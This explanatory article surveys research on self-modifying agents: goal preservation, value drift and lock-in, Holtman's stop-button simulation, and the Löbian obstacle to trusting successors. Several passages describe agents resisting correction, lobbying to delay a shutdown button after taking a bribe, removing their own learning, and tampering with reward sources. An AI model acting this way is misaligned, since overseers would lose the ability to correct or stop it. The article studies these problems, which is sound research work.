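# How a self-modifying agent's values can be fixed at the moment it learns to trust its successor

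## What it means for an agent to change itself and keep its values

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in the light of what it believes and what it wants. The standard model has three parts. The agent's beliefs assign a probability to each outcome that an action might bring about. Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Its decision rule turns the two into a choice, and the usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

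$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here P stands for the agent's beliefs, U for its utility function, and "arg max" for the rule of picking the highest-scoring action. An agent's values are whatever U expresses, whether or not the agent could put them into words.

Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own later decisions, including building a replacement. The successor is the agent that acts afterwards, whether it is a changed version of the original or a new system. An agent that can modify itself has to decide whether it can trust its successor. Every later version may inherit the values the agent holds when it makes that decision, even if more thought would have changed them.

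Suppose a family puts a software system in charge of its farm. Nobody can write down everything the family wants from the land, so the system learns from what the family approves, rejects and complains about. By spring it has learned that they want good harvests at low cost, but not that they care about the trout in the stream, because nothing it has done has harmed the fish. That spring it also becomes able to write its own replacement.

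### Why rewriting oneself and building a successor are one problem

Most formal models of rational choice don't allow for an agent that changes itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, calls such models dualistic because the agent is outside its environment, as a player is outside a video game, and only actions and observations pass between them. Its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot appear in any of the environments it reasons about, and it never has to consider whether it will remain the same agent.

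An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and its actions can alter its own program as they can any other object. Demski and Garrabrant argue that for such an agent there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time. The farm system can overwrite its own files tonight, or it can install a new program on another machine and switch itself off. In both cases, tonight's system chooses the program that will run the farm tomorrow.

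The distinction between an agent changing itself and building a successor is not fundamental. It seems so to people because they change all the time and cannot build copies of themselves, but this need not be true of other agents. There is still a practical difference, since Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent building another agent faces the problem of passing on its values more directly. An agent changing itself can try to leave its utility function alone, whereas a new agent has to be given one. Leaving it alone may still fail, because the agent may learn a better description of the world that lacks the concepts it used to state its goal.

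Demski and Garrabrant treat succession as a special kind of principal–agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting a delegate to act in one's interest. Each side has all the power in a sense, the initial agent because it decides exactly what the successor will be, and the successor because it is much more intelligent. The problem arises when a human builds an AI system, when an agent wants to rely on its future selves, and when an AI system builds something smarter than itself. Royal families face it too, as do founders who want an organization to keep its purpose after they leave.

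It is hard for an agent to change itself and keep its values, partly because it may not fully understand its own goals, and it can hardly guarantee that a successor will serve a goal it cannot write out. Delegation is also pointless unless the successor can learn and do things that the initial agent cannot, so the initial agent cannot check every decision in advance. Similarly, a driver going to an unfamiliar city plans the route but not each step after arriving, and trusts a later self to work out the rest. The task is also hard for the successor, which must respect the goals of a predecessor it can see is inconsistent, in situations that the predecessor could not have understood.

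### Reflection problems

A reflection problem is a question an agent must settle about its own reasoning or values before it can justify trusting a successor. Three of these problems matter here, and an agent can solve one without solving the others.

One question is whether the successor reasons soundly, since it will reach conclusions that the present agent has not reached and will act on them. Researchers first studied this with agents that work by formal proof. According to LessWrong's short entry *tiling agents*, trust in that setting comes from a proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, obstructs such proofs. The word "tiling" compares agents that produce similar agents, which do the same in turn, to a repeating pattern on a floor. *seeking collaborators*, a call for research partners on the Alignment Forum, defines tiling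 more generally: a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have it, no self-modification will change it. In *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from the research training program MATS, Demski writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

An agent also needs a decision rule that does not recommend its own replacement. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take the closed box alone. The causal agent reasons that its choice cannot change a past prediction, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that if the same agent writes the code of a new agent that will meet the predictor later, it will give the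 new agent a different rule, because the code it writes now will help cause the later prediction. On the usual analysis, the new agent takes account of predictions that anyone makes from its code after its creation but ignores earlier ones, so its decision rule depends on when it was written.

*Seeking collaborators* turns this into a general standard, by which an architecture is "no good" if an agent of that design would, given the choice, rewrite itself into something that no longer fits the design. Most existing decision theories fail this standard, and some safety measures may too. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the better options in a trusted set instead of pushing for the very best one. This limits the damage from a slightly wrong goal, but a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. The concern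 applies even where nobody plans to let a system modify itself, because if the system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers have to make sure it never gets one.

The remaining problem is value loading, getting the intended values into a more capable system. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people do not know exactly what they want, and that strong optimization magnifies small gaps between what they say they want and what they really want. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, also observes that learning values is quite unlike learning facts, because the agent already has values while it learns others. Those existing values affect how willingly it takes on the new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. If the farm system already aims to keep costs low, it has a motive not to ask about the stream. It also cannot assume that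 the owners have an answer ready, since they may never have thought about the trout.

An agent could settle the questions about reasoning and decision rules long before it settles the one about its values. A proof that a successor will faithfully maximize a utility function U holds for any U. *Seeking collaborators* comes close to conceding this about its most tractable line of work. Researchers might complete that work without learning much about how humans can trust AI, because it mainly covers AI systems whose values someone has already specified.

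### The claim in four steps

The possibility that an agent becomes able to trust a successor before it knows what the successor should want leads to the following argument.

1. The agent is still learning its values.
2. At some time t it solves its reflection problem, and so has grounds to trust a successor of a certain design.
3. It builds that successor, choosing the one that is best by its own lights at t.
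4. The successor preserves what it received, and passes it on to its own successors in the same way.

If all four hold, the agent keeps the values it had at t, regardless of what it would have learned afterward. The argument's steps come from separate lines of work rather than a single founding paper. Joining them is an inference, so the conclusion is no stronger than the weakest step.

The steps also hold for different reasons. The agent is still learning because its builders made it that way. Time t is a matter of chance with respect to the values, since the agent's ability to verify a successor and its knowledge of what its owners want may grow at quite different speeds. The choice of successor follows from the formula above, which at time t uses only the agent's beliefs and utility function at that time. Preservation is the goal of research on tiling, but a method that reliably passes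 on good values will pass on mistaken ones just as reliably.

How strongly the argument applies depends on what the agent actually values at t. If the farm system values only large, cheap harvests, its successor receives frozen values, which are copied as they stood at one moment and cannot be revised. But the system might instead value whatever the owners want and treat harvests as its best guess so far. A successor that preserved that value would keep asking the owners what they want and would eventually learn about the trout. The argument therefore applies most strongly to an agent that has come to treat a provisional answer as its goal.

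### Drift, lock-in and endorsed revision

Value drift is change in an agent's values, over time or across successors, that the earlier agent would not endorse. It can happen without bad intentions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), for instance, language models rewriting their own prompts dropped the vocabulary of at least one core value, such as honesty or safety, in 22 of 54 runs. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) defines a related problem, intent drift, as successive updates shifting an agent's priorities away from its intended goals or constraints. Intent drift is judged by what the designers meant and value drift by what the earlier agent would endorse, so the two judgments differ whenever the earlier agent misunderstood its designers. For example, if the earlier agent cared only about harvests, it would regard a replacement that began to protect the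 trout as having drifted, even though the replacement had moved closer to what the family intended.

An endorsed revision is a change that the earlier agent would accept if it saw the reasons for it. The later agent's approval proves little, because an agent whose values have changed will normally approve of the new ones. Societies that came to abhor slavery call the change moral progress, and a system whose values had decayed could describe its own history the same way. Relying on the earlier agent also has a drawback, since a less capable agent may be unable to follow the argument that persuaded its successor. The dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* asks what makes a change in a human being's values legitimate or illegitimate, and allows that changing one's own values on purpose can sometimes be rational. A complete theory of trust between agents would need to answer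 the same question about agents.

Lock-in is a state in which values can no longer be revised, even for reasons that would once have been accepted. Writers on the long-term future first used the term for whole societies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies it to a single person whom an AI system keeps "unnaturally" attached to one set of preferences while they interact. In the succession problem, the term applies to the utility function of an agent and its line of successors.

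Drift in an agent's values can become locked in. A system that has to balance two values makes its task easier by dropping one, and *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* says the lost value is unlikely ever to come back. This is probably because nothing left in the system gives weight to restoring it. One remedy the paper suggests is to keep the system from moving too far from its starting point.

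Yet preventing drift can also produce lock-in. From time t, drift and endorsed revision look the same, because in both cases a later agent maximizes something other than the present U. A safeguard that forbids every change to U therefore stops both. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* distinguishes drift in the criteria for judging updates from the distortion that a fixed but biased judge can introduce. Freezing the criteria prevents that drift but makes any bias in them permanent.

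The farm system might fix its utility function in spring so that a careless rewrite can't corrupt its goals. In summer the trout die and the owners protest. The system's replacement understands why they object, but the utility function it inherited gives dead trout no weight, so the protest matters only to the extent that angry owners might interfere with the harvest.

A more selective safeguard would allow changes that rest on good reasons and block those that come from error or manipulation. The agent would have to choose a test for telling them apart at time t, with the understanding it had then. A test that is too loose would let values drift again, but one that is too strict would keep the agent and each of its successors from considering arguments they ought to hear. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that any AI that takes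 over high-stakes decisions should change its values in response to new evidence and its desires only for good reasons. He opposes lock-in except for an AI with "some strong reason" to think that it has found the correct values. An agent that has just learned to trust its successor may wrongly believe it has such a reason.

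## Why an agent judges a changed self by its present goals

An agent deciding whether to change its goals has to compare the future where it changes them with the future where it doesn't. It makes this comparison before the change, so it can only use its present goals to judge. A later self with different goals usually looks like a poor choice by that standard. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built on this observation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

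### Omohundro's argument

The argument starts from the fact that self-modifications have lasting effects. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro points out that a system that improves its algorithms will perform better from then on, while one that subtly alters its goals may behave badly from then on, as judged by the goals it has today. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against its original goal, not just neglect it.

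A system that understands this has a reason to examine itself closely before it changes anything, and to make its goals explicit. Its builders may have left those goals implicit in an algorithm. Later versions will also want to modify themselves, and their changes can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear. An agent would then have to write down its values before it had finished learning them. If the farm system did this in spring, it would list harvests and costs but leave out the trout.

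Omohundro also gives a reason to expect powerful systems to have something like a utility function to protect. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove those that were easy to fix. Economic theory implies that a system with no such weaknesses left behaves as if it maximized expected utility. This argument describes the limit of self-improvement, and actual systems may stop well short of it.

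He doubts that designers could avoid the issue by forbidding self-modification. A system that gains from a change will look for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a proxy agent to do the computations it is forbidden to do itself. That proxy would be a successor, so the system would again have to choose its successor's goals.

### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's reasoning assumes that the agent looks ahead in a particular way. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that the conclusion depends on this assumption. At each time step in their model, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function to use at the next step. It can always keep its present one.

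A utility function here gives each step a score between 0 and 1 in the light of everything that has happened so far. The agent adds up the scores of all future steps, counting each step a little less than the one before it by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Its policy is the rule that picks its next action from the history so far. Everitt and colleagues then define three agents, which differ in the value Q that they put on an action at time t:

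$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and 𝔼 is the average over what the agent expects. In a forecast labeled "same policy", the policy being evaluated keeps choosing every action, even if the agent modifies itself. In a forecast labeled "actual policy", each later action comes from the policy the agent will have by then.

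The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will hold at that point. The ignorant agent uses its present function, but it predicts the future as though modifying itself had no effect on its later behavior. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it takes into account how its changed self would behave.

Suppose someone offers the farm system a new utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1. Under its present function, next season's harvest will score 0.8 if the system keeps that function and 0.1 if it accepts the new one, because its later self would then have no reason to water the crops. For that single season, the three agents would calculate as follows.

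| Agent | Value of keeping the present goal | Value of accepting the new goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1.0 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent, so it may accept |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic program enters the command and may then care only about preventing anyone from reversing the change. They warn that designers can build a hedonistic agent by accident if they make it optimize its utility of the moment at every step, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect rewards. Designers who think of the agent as separate from its environment will typically build an ignorant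 agent, which could damage its own circuits without expecting any harm.

The realistic agent is the one Omohundro had in mind, but it refuses good offers on the same grounds as bad ones. Suppose the new utility function values the trout as well as the harvest, and a system with this function would spray less near the stream and bring in a harvest worth 0.7. The realistic agent compares 0.7 with 0.8 and refuses. The trout's survival adds nothing to the 0.7, because the present function gives the trout no weight. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a similar case, in which a chess robot resists being made to value checkers too, since it would then play less chess.

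### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic formula. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever policies such an agent later adopts, they choose actions that are just as good by its first utility function:

$$Q_{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

Here π₁ is the first policy, πₜ is the policy at step t, and h is any history that the agent's choices can lead to. Both sides use the utility function the agent started with.

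The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, the new policy has a lower expected score than the first policy. An optimal agent therefore does not adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

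The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between options that it scores equally.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumptions that the agent foresees the effects of a modification and scores those effects with its current utility function. It also requires that the agent always choose the best action, that its utility function not reward or punish modifications in themselves, and that its observations not depend on how it has modified itself.

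Even under these assumptions, the guarantee has gaps. It covers only the histories that the agent's choices can produce, so a later policy could be bad in situations that should never arise. It also does not protect the information the utility function depends on. The chess program might keep its utility function intact but tamper with the chessboard program to receive the reward for winning without having won.

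### When the agent chooses imperfectly

No agent in a complicated world always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model and relaxed this assumption. Their "ε-optimizer" picks actions whose expected discounted utility falls short of the best available by at most a small amount ε. Without self-modification, the shortfall stays within ε at every step. With it, the value that the agent can lose from step t onward, compared with keeping its first policy, is at most

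$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term comes from discounting. When the agent looks ahead from step 1, a loss of size δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ. The agent tolerates any loss whose discounted size is below ε, so the size of the loss it can tolerate grows exponentially with the loss's distance in time. The second term is the most that any agent could gain or lose from a given step onward.

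If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a perfect future is worth 10. The possible loss grows from 0.01 to about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it reaches the full 10, and the agent's later versions may be doing nothing that its first version wanted. The possible loss grows faster if the agent discounts more heavily. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the future's whole value may be lost by step 9.

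At step 1, the agent expects to lose at most ε, so someone who discounted the future as it does would have little reason to object. Tětek and colleagues argue that people usually don't discount the future that way. Designers may use discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, while still caring how the agent behaves later.

Imperfect knowledge turns out to be different. Tětek and colleagues considered perfect optimizers with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor, and found that self-modification did not make the worst case any worse. If the utility function misjudges each step by at most ε, the agent loses at most

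$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best it could do by the correct function. For the values above this is 0.2, and it is the same at step 67 as at step 1. Beliefs that are wrong by up to 0.01 can cost about 1.65, a larger loss but again one that does not grow. The reason is that such an agent chooses the best successor according to its nearly correct knowledge, and so never accepts one that it considers worse.

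A loss that does not grow can still be large. If the utility function can be wrong by 0.5 per step, the formula gives a loss of 10, which is all the utility available. Leaving out a value such as the trout could easily cause an error of that size. The error also does not shrink over time in the model, because a perfect optimizer with a wrong utility function has no reason to correct it.

Tětek and colleagues' bounds describe how badly an imperfect agent could deteriorate in the worst case. They assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any moment and that no human can correct it. The bounds still weaken one step in the argument that an agent's values become frozen, because an agent that chooses its successors imperfectly may not pass on what it valued when it first learned to trust them.

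### When the world responds to the change

Even a perfect optimizer will sometimes give up its goals if doing so brings a large enough reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent of the realistic kind with perfect foresight. The agent runs a factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. Holtman added a correction term to the agent's reward function, the rule that scores each step, so that it would not lobby to delay the button press.

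He first gave the agent the chance to change its own reward for electric cars without losing any production. If the new reward was still below 2, the agent was indifferent, because it would go on building petrol cars until the button was pressed either way. If the new reward was 2 or more, the agent refused, because its successor might then build the wrong cars. The agent was protecting its behavior, so it let its reward function change wherever it foresaw no effect on that behavior. An agent with less than perfect foresight might give up parts of its goals that turned out to matter later.

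Holtman then introduced the "Bribal Cat", a creature that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction term. The agent turned down bribes of 4 cars or fewer and accepted bribes of 6 or more. The successor then lobbied for a delay, and people pressed the button after step 9 instead of step 6. In some runs the agent began lobbying before it took the bribe, to leave its successor in the position that would score best by the original function.

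A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function made the agent harder to bribe, but it still accepted a bribe of 5,006 cars, 5,000 of which made up for the penalty. Holtman warns that an agent with a very large penalty might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, and that anyone could extort it by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was barely credible.

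This agent does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that an agent's modifications do not affect what it observes, and the Cat pays only if the agent modifies itself. Omohundro had already allowed for exceptions of this general kind, which arise because a utility function is a physical object that can have effects. In his talk, he mentions an agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero, and another that deletes parts of its function to save memory. He considers both unlikely. He takes another case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more seriously. In it, an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the function to its opponents to deter them. According to a later account in Self-Aware Systems, a very poor system might also accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep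 some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine such cases in detail in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the thesis holds that in any environment, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) They first consider the objection that if an agent could better achieve its present goals by acting as if it had different ones, it could simply act that way and keep its goals. They respond with an example in which a villain points a gun at the agent and has a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts the function he demands. The scanner would detect pretending, so the best action by the agent's present utility function is to replace that function.

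Miller and colleagues expect most such changes to occur only when an agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to make them. The exception could still matter for a young system that depends on its developers. In the story that opens their paper, an AI system that wants only paperclips changes its goals to give equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will not switch it off. The change is a success by its original goal, because the system expects to make more paperclips if it stays on.

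An agent can also approve a series of changes, one at a time, that lead to a result it would have rejected at the start. In a preprint of the same paper, Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer. To make the alliance binding, each adopts a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally, because it expects this to produce more of its favorite product. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because their shared utility function ranks peace with a great many thumbtacks and no paperclips above war. The former paperclip maximizer now wants paperclips gone, although it judged both changes by the goals it had at the time.

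The preprint suggests that, as a safeguard, the agent could accompany the first change with a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But this aversion would also preserve a mistaken original goal. It might make the agent less attractive as an ally too, because its partners want to know that its new goals will last.

### What the theorem leaves out

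These results concern whether an agent keeps its initial goals, not whether those goals are good. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function and assume that this function captures what its designers want. They acknowledge that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". A realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in that function.

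The theorem also applies when the agent's goals are unfinished. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning works by altering the utility function as the agent gains experience, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. In spring, the farm system can foresee that the owners' complaints will change its utility function and that its harvests will then fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Judged by its present function, the system gains by removing the learning process. Similarly, an agent that sometimes tries apparently inferior actions to find out more about the world expects to score lower for doing so and may decide to stop.

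The outcome is different under value uncertainty, where the system treats harvests as only its best guess at what the owners want. Asking the owners then raises its expected score, so the theorem implies that the system will also preserve its habit of asking when it modifies itself.

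## Why a less capable agent struggles to trust a more capable successor

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent can foresee how its changed self will behave. An agent that builds something more capable than itself usually can't, so it has to judge the successor from what it knows about the successor's reasoning and goals.

### The Vingean principle

The LessWrong article *Vingean reflection* illustrates this kind of judgment with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible moves and replies. From this they concluded that it was trying to win and would reason effectively about how to do so, which was enough for them to decide to run it.

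*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), an early draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), requires theories of self-modification to satisfy the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the principle, a result about trust must allow for a parent that cannot predict what its successor will do, so the parent has to reason about the successor's general properties. A parent that approves its successor by checking a complete list of the successor's future actions does not meet this requirement, even if every check succeeds.

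*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) addresses the hardest case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. But the principle applies between equals too. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without having planned all its later ones. Any agent with limited computing power seems to need this ability, as does a driver who sets off for an unfamiliar city without having planned every turn.

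### Löb's theorem

The strongest general ground for trust would be a proof that whatever the successor concludes is true. Suppose the parent and its successor both reason within a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough to include ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs by coding them as numbers. Let Prov(A) be the arithmetical statement that T proves A. To trust T completely, an agent would have to accept, for every statement A, that if T proves A then A is true:

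$$\mathrm{Prov}(A) \rightarrow A$$

Logicians say that a system is sound if this holds for everything it proves. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits how much of its own soundness a system can prove:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \big(\mathrm{Prov}(A) \rightarrow A\big), \text{ then } T \vdash A$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when T can prove A itself.

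The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A, and add the assumption "A is false" to T. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove A, because a proof of A would make A true. If T does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that "A is false" contradicts the axioms of T, so T proves A.

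Every theorem of T may still be true, and an outside observer with stronger axioms may be able to prove that, but an agent reasoning within T cannot.

### A parent that acts only on proof

In the model that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, a parent agent takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b leads to G, where G is the statement that the goal is achieved. Before the parent can build a child that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the child does will lead to G, because building the child is itself an action.

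The parent can get part of the way by examining the child's design. If the child takes an action c, then the child must have found a proof in T that c leads to G:

$$\text{child does } c \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Prov}(c \rightarrow G)$$

But the parent needs to know that c really does lead to G, and not just that T proves it. So it has to prove the following for every action c that the child might take:

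$$\mathrm{Prov}(c \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (c \rightarrow G)$$

This has the same form as the statement in Löb's theorem, with "c leads to G" in place of A. The parent can prove it for a given action only if it can already prove that the action leads to G. To approve the child, it would therefore have to prove that every possible action leads to G. For example, the farm system would have to prove in advance that burning down the barn leads to a good harvest. It needs to establish only that the child won't burn the barn without a valid proof, and that no such proof exists, but it cannot derive this from the child's rule.

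This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle does not depend on the child being more intelligent. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, raises the question of why an agent without this kind of trust should even believe its own continued existence is valuable.

### Trust down a ladder of weaker systems

A parent can prove the soundness of a system weaker than its own. Start with a basic system T₀, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Form T₁ by adding the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, then form T₂ by adding the same assumption about T₁, and so on:

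$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \{\mathrm{Prov}_{T_k}(A) \rightarrow A,\ \text{for every } A\}$$

A parent that reasons in T₅ can approve a child that reasons in T₄, because T₅ includes the assumption that T₄ is sound. The child can then approve a grandchild that reasons in T₃. Each generation loses one level, and an agent at T₀ cannot approve any successor of this kind. A system that started at level 1,000 and rewrote itself every day would run out of levels in less than three years. Logicians can extend the sequence of theories beyond every finite level, but any descent through it still ends after finitely many steps.

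A level or two of logical strength may make little difference to a farm, and a child with weaker axioms could still be faster and better informed than its parent. The larger problem is that improvement has to stop after a number of generations that the builders fix at the start, whether or not the system has finished improving. The parent also cannot trust a peer that uses the same axioms, however well it understands how that peer works.

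### Proofs about proofs

Another approach keeps the axioms and changes what the agent may act on. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a statement A₀. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A₀. The machine still can't act until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise with the machine's own reasoning, for instance if it has a short proof that A₀ is provable but the proof of A₀ itself would be astronomically long.

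Both cases are easy to fix by letting the machine act on a proof that A₀ is provable as well as on a proof of A₀. *Working through a small tiling result*, a LessWrong post by Payor (2025), uses a similar idea to obtain basic tiling. The parent proves that its successor will have a proof of safety, instead of proving safety directly. Payor says that someone else suggested the idea 13 years earlier. By Löb's theorem, the parent still cannot infer "this is safe" from "there will be a proof that this is safe", so its designers have to decide that the weaker conclusion is good enough to act on.

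Weaver shows that this remedy does not cover every case. The machine might prove that A₀ is either true or provable. Either would justify acting, but the machine can't tell which holds, so it has neither of the proofs its rule requires. Or it might know that it can prove a safety condition for each day but be unable to conclude that the condition holds on all days.

He deals with these cases by introducing assertible statements, which an agent has a perfect rational justification for asserting. In his system, any true statement is assertible, but there is no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. A₀ is assertible if it is true or if it is provable, so the machine can conclude that A₀ is assertible without knowing which possibility holds. It can then act if its designers allow it to act on assertible statements.

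Restoring the missing rule, that everything assertible is true, would create a contradiction. Let L be the statement "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so L must be false. The restored rule would then imply that L is not assertible, which would make L true as well as false.

An agent of Weaver's kind can trust itself only because it stops short of the conclusion it wants. It can establish that "the harvest will succeed" is assertible, but it cannot conclude from this alone that the harvest will succeed. Weaver proves that, if his starting axioms are sound, no false statement of arithmetic comes out as assertible in the system. That reassures an outsider who already accepts those axioms, but an agent reasoning within them cannot prove that they are sound.

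Other ways of restoring trust between equals can allow bad reasoning. Suppose the farm system has to repair a sluice gate, and any day will do. It repairs the gate today unless it can prove that the gate will be repaired later. Monday's system reasons that Tuesday's system will either repair the gate or put it off, and will put it off only after proving that a later system will repair it. Monday's system trusts that whatever Tuesday's system proves is true, so it concludes that the gate will be repaired either way and leaves it alone. Every later system reasons the same way, so no system ever repairs the gate.

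This is the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that in one logical model of self-modifying agents, naive approaches either permit such reasoning or leave the agent with too little trust in itself. Researchers have since found designs that avoid both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle. But *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory", and adds that their flaws are harder to see because they work on the known examples.

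### Is a proof of soundness too much to ask?

In an online exchange about the obstacle, one critic accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs that rest on it but denied that they make trust difficult. People rely on their own reasoning without first proving it sound, and the critic argued that a definition of trust is faulty if an agent cannot trust itself under it. On this view, designers can build the parent to accept valid proofs from the child. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because the parent never has to prove that the shared logic is sound.

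The critic's opponent replied that trusting an agent means being willing to rely on it for important tasks. A parent can accept theorems out of built-in habit if its child only reports them, but if the child will act on them, the parent has to decide whether to switch it on. If the parent may decide only by proofs in the shared logic, it again needs a proof that the logic is sound. If its built-in habits amount to a stronger logic, it can approve a child that uses the weaker one, but this repeats the ladder, in which each child uses a weaker logic than its parent. The critic granted that making sure the child would act as promised was a separate problem, but the opponent considered it the main one.

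The reply seems right about agents that make every decision by proof. The objection still has some force against designing agents that way, since even the parent relies on axioms it has never proved sound. Developers of real systems have usually had to settle for less than proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2026), for instance, describes a program that rewrites its own code and tests each change on coding benchmarks. The program is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial, which the paper says is impossible in practice for most changes.

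Proof may still be useful for narrower guarantees. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), proposes that each modification to a self-modifying program should carry a proof, so that others can establish properties of the whole system. This avoids the obstacle where someone can check the proof before the change takes effect. A parent that hands over open-ended decisions can't check these proofs in advance, because its successor will write them later.

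### Trust as having no wish to interfere

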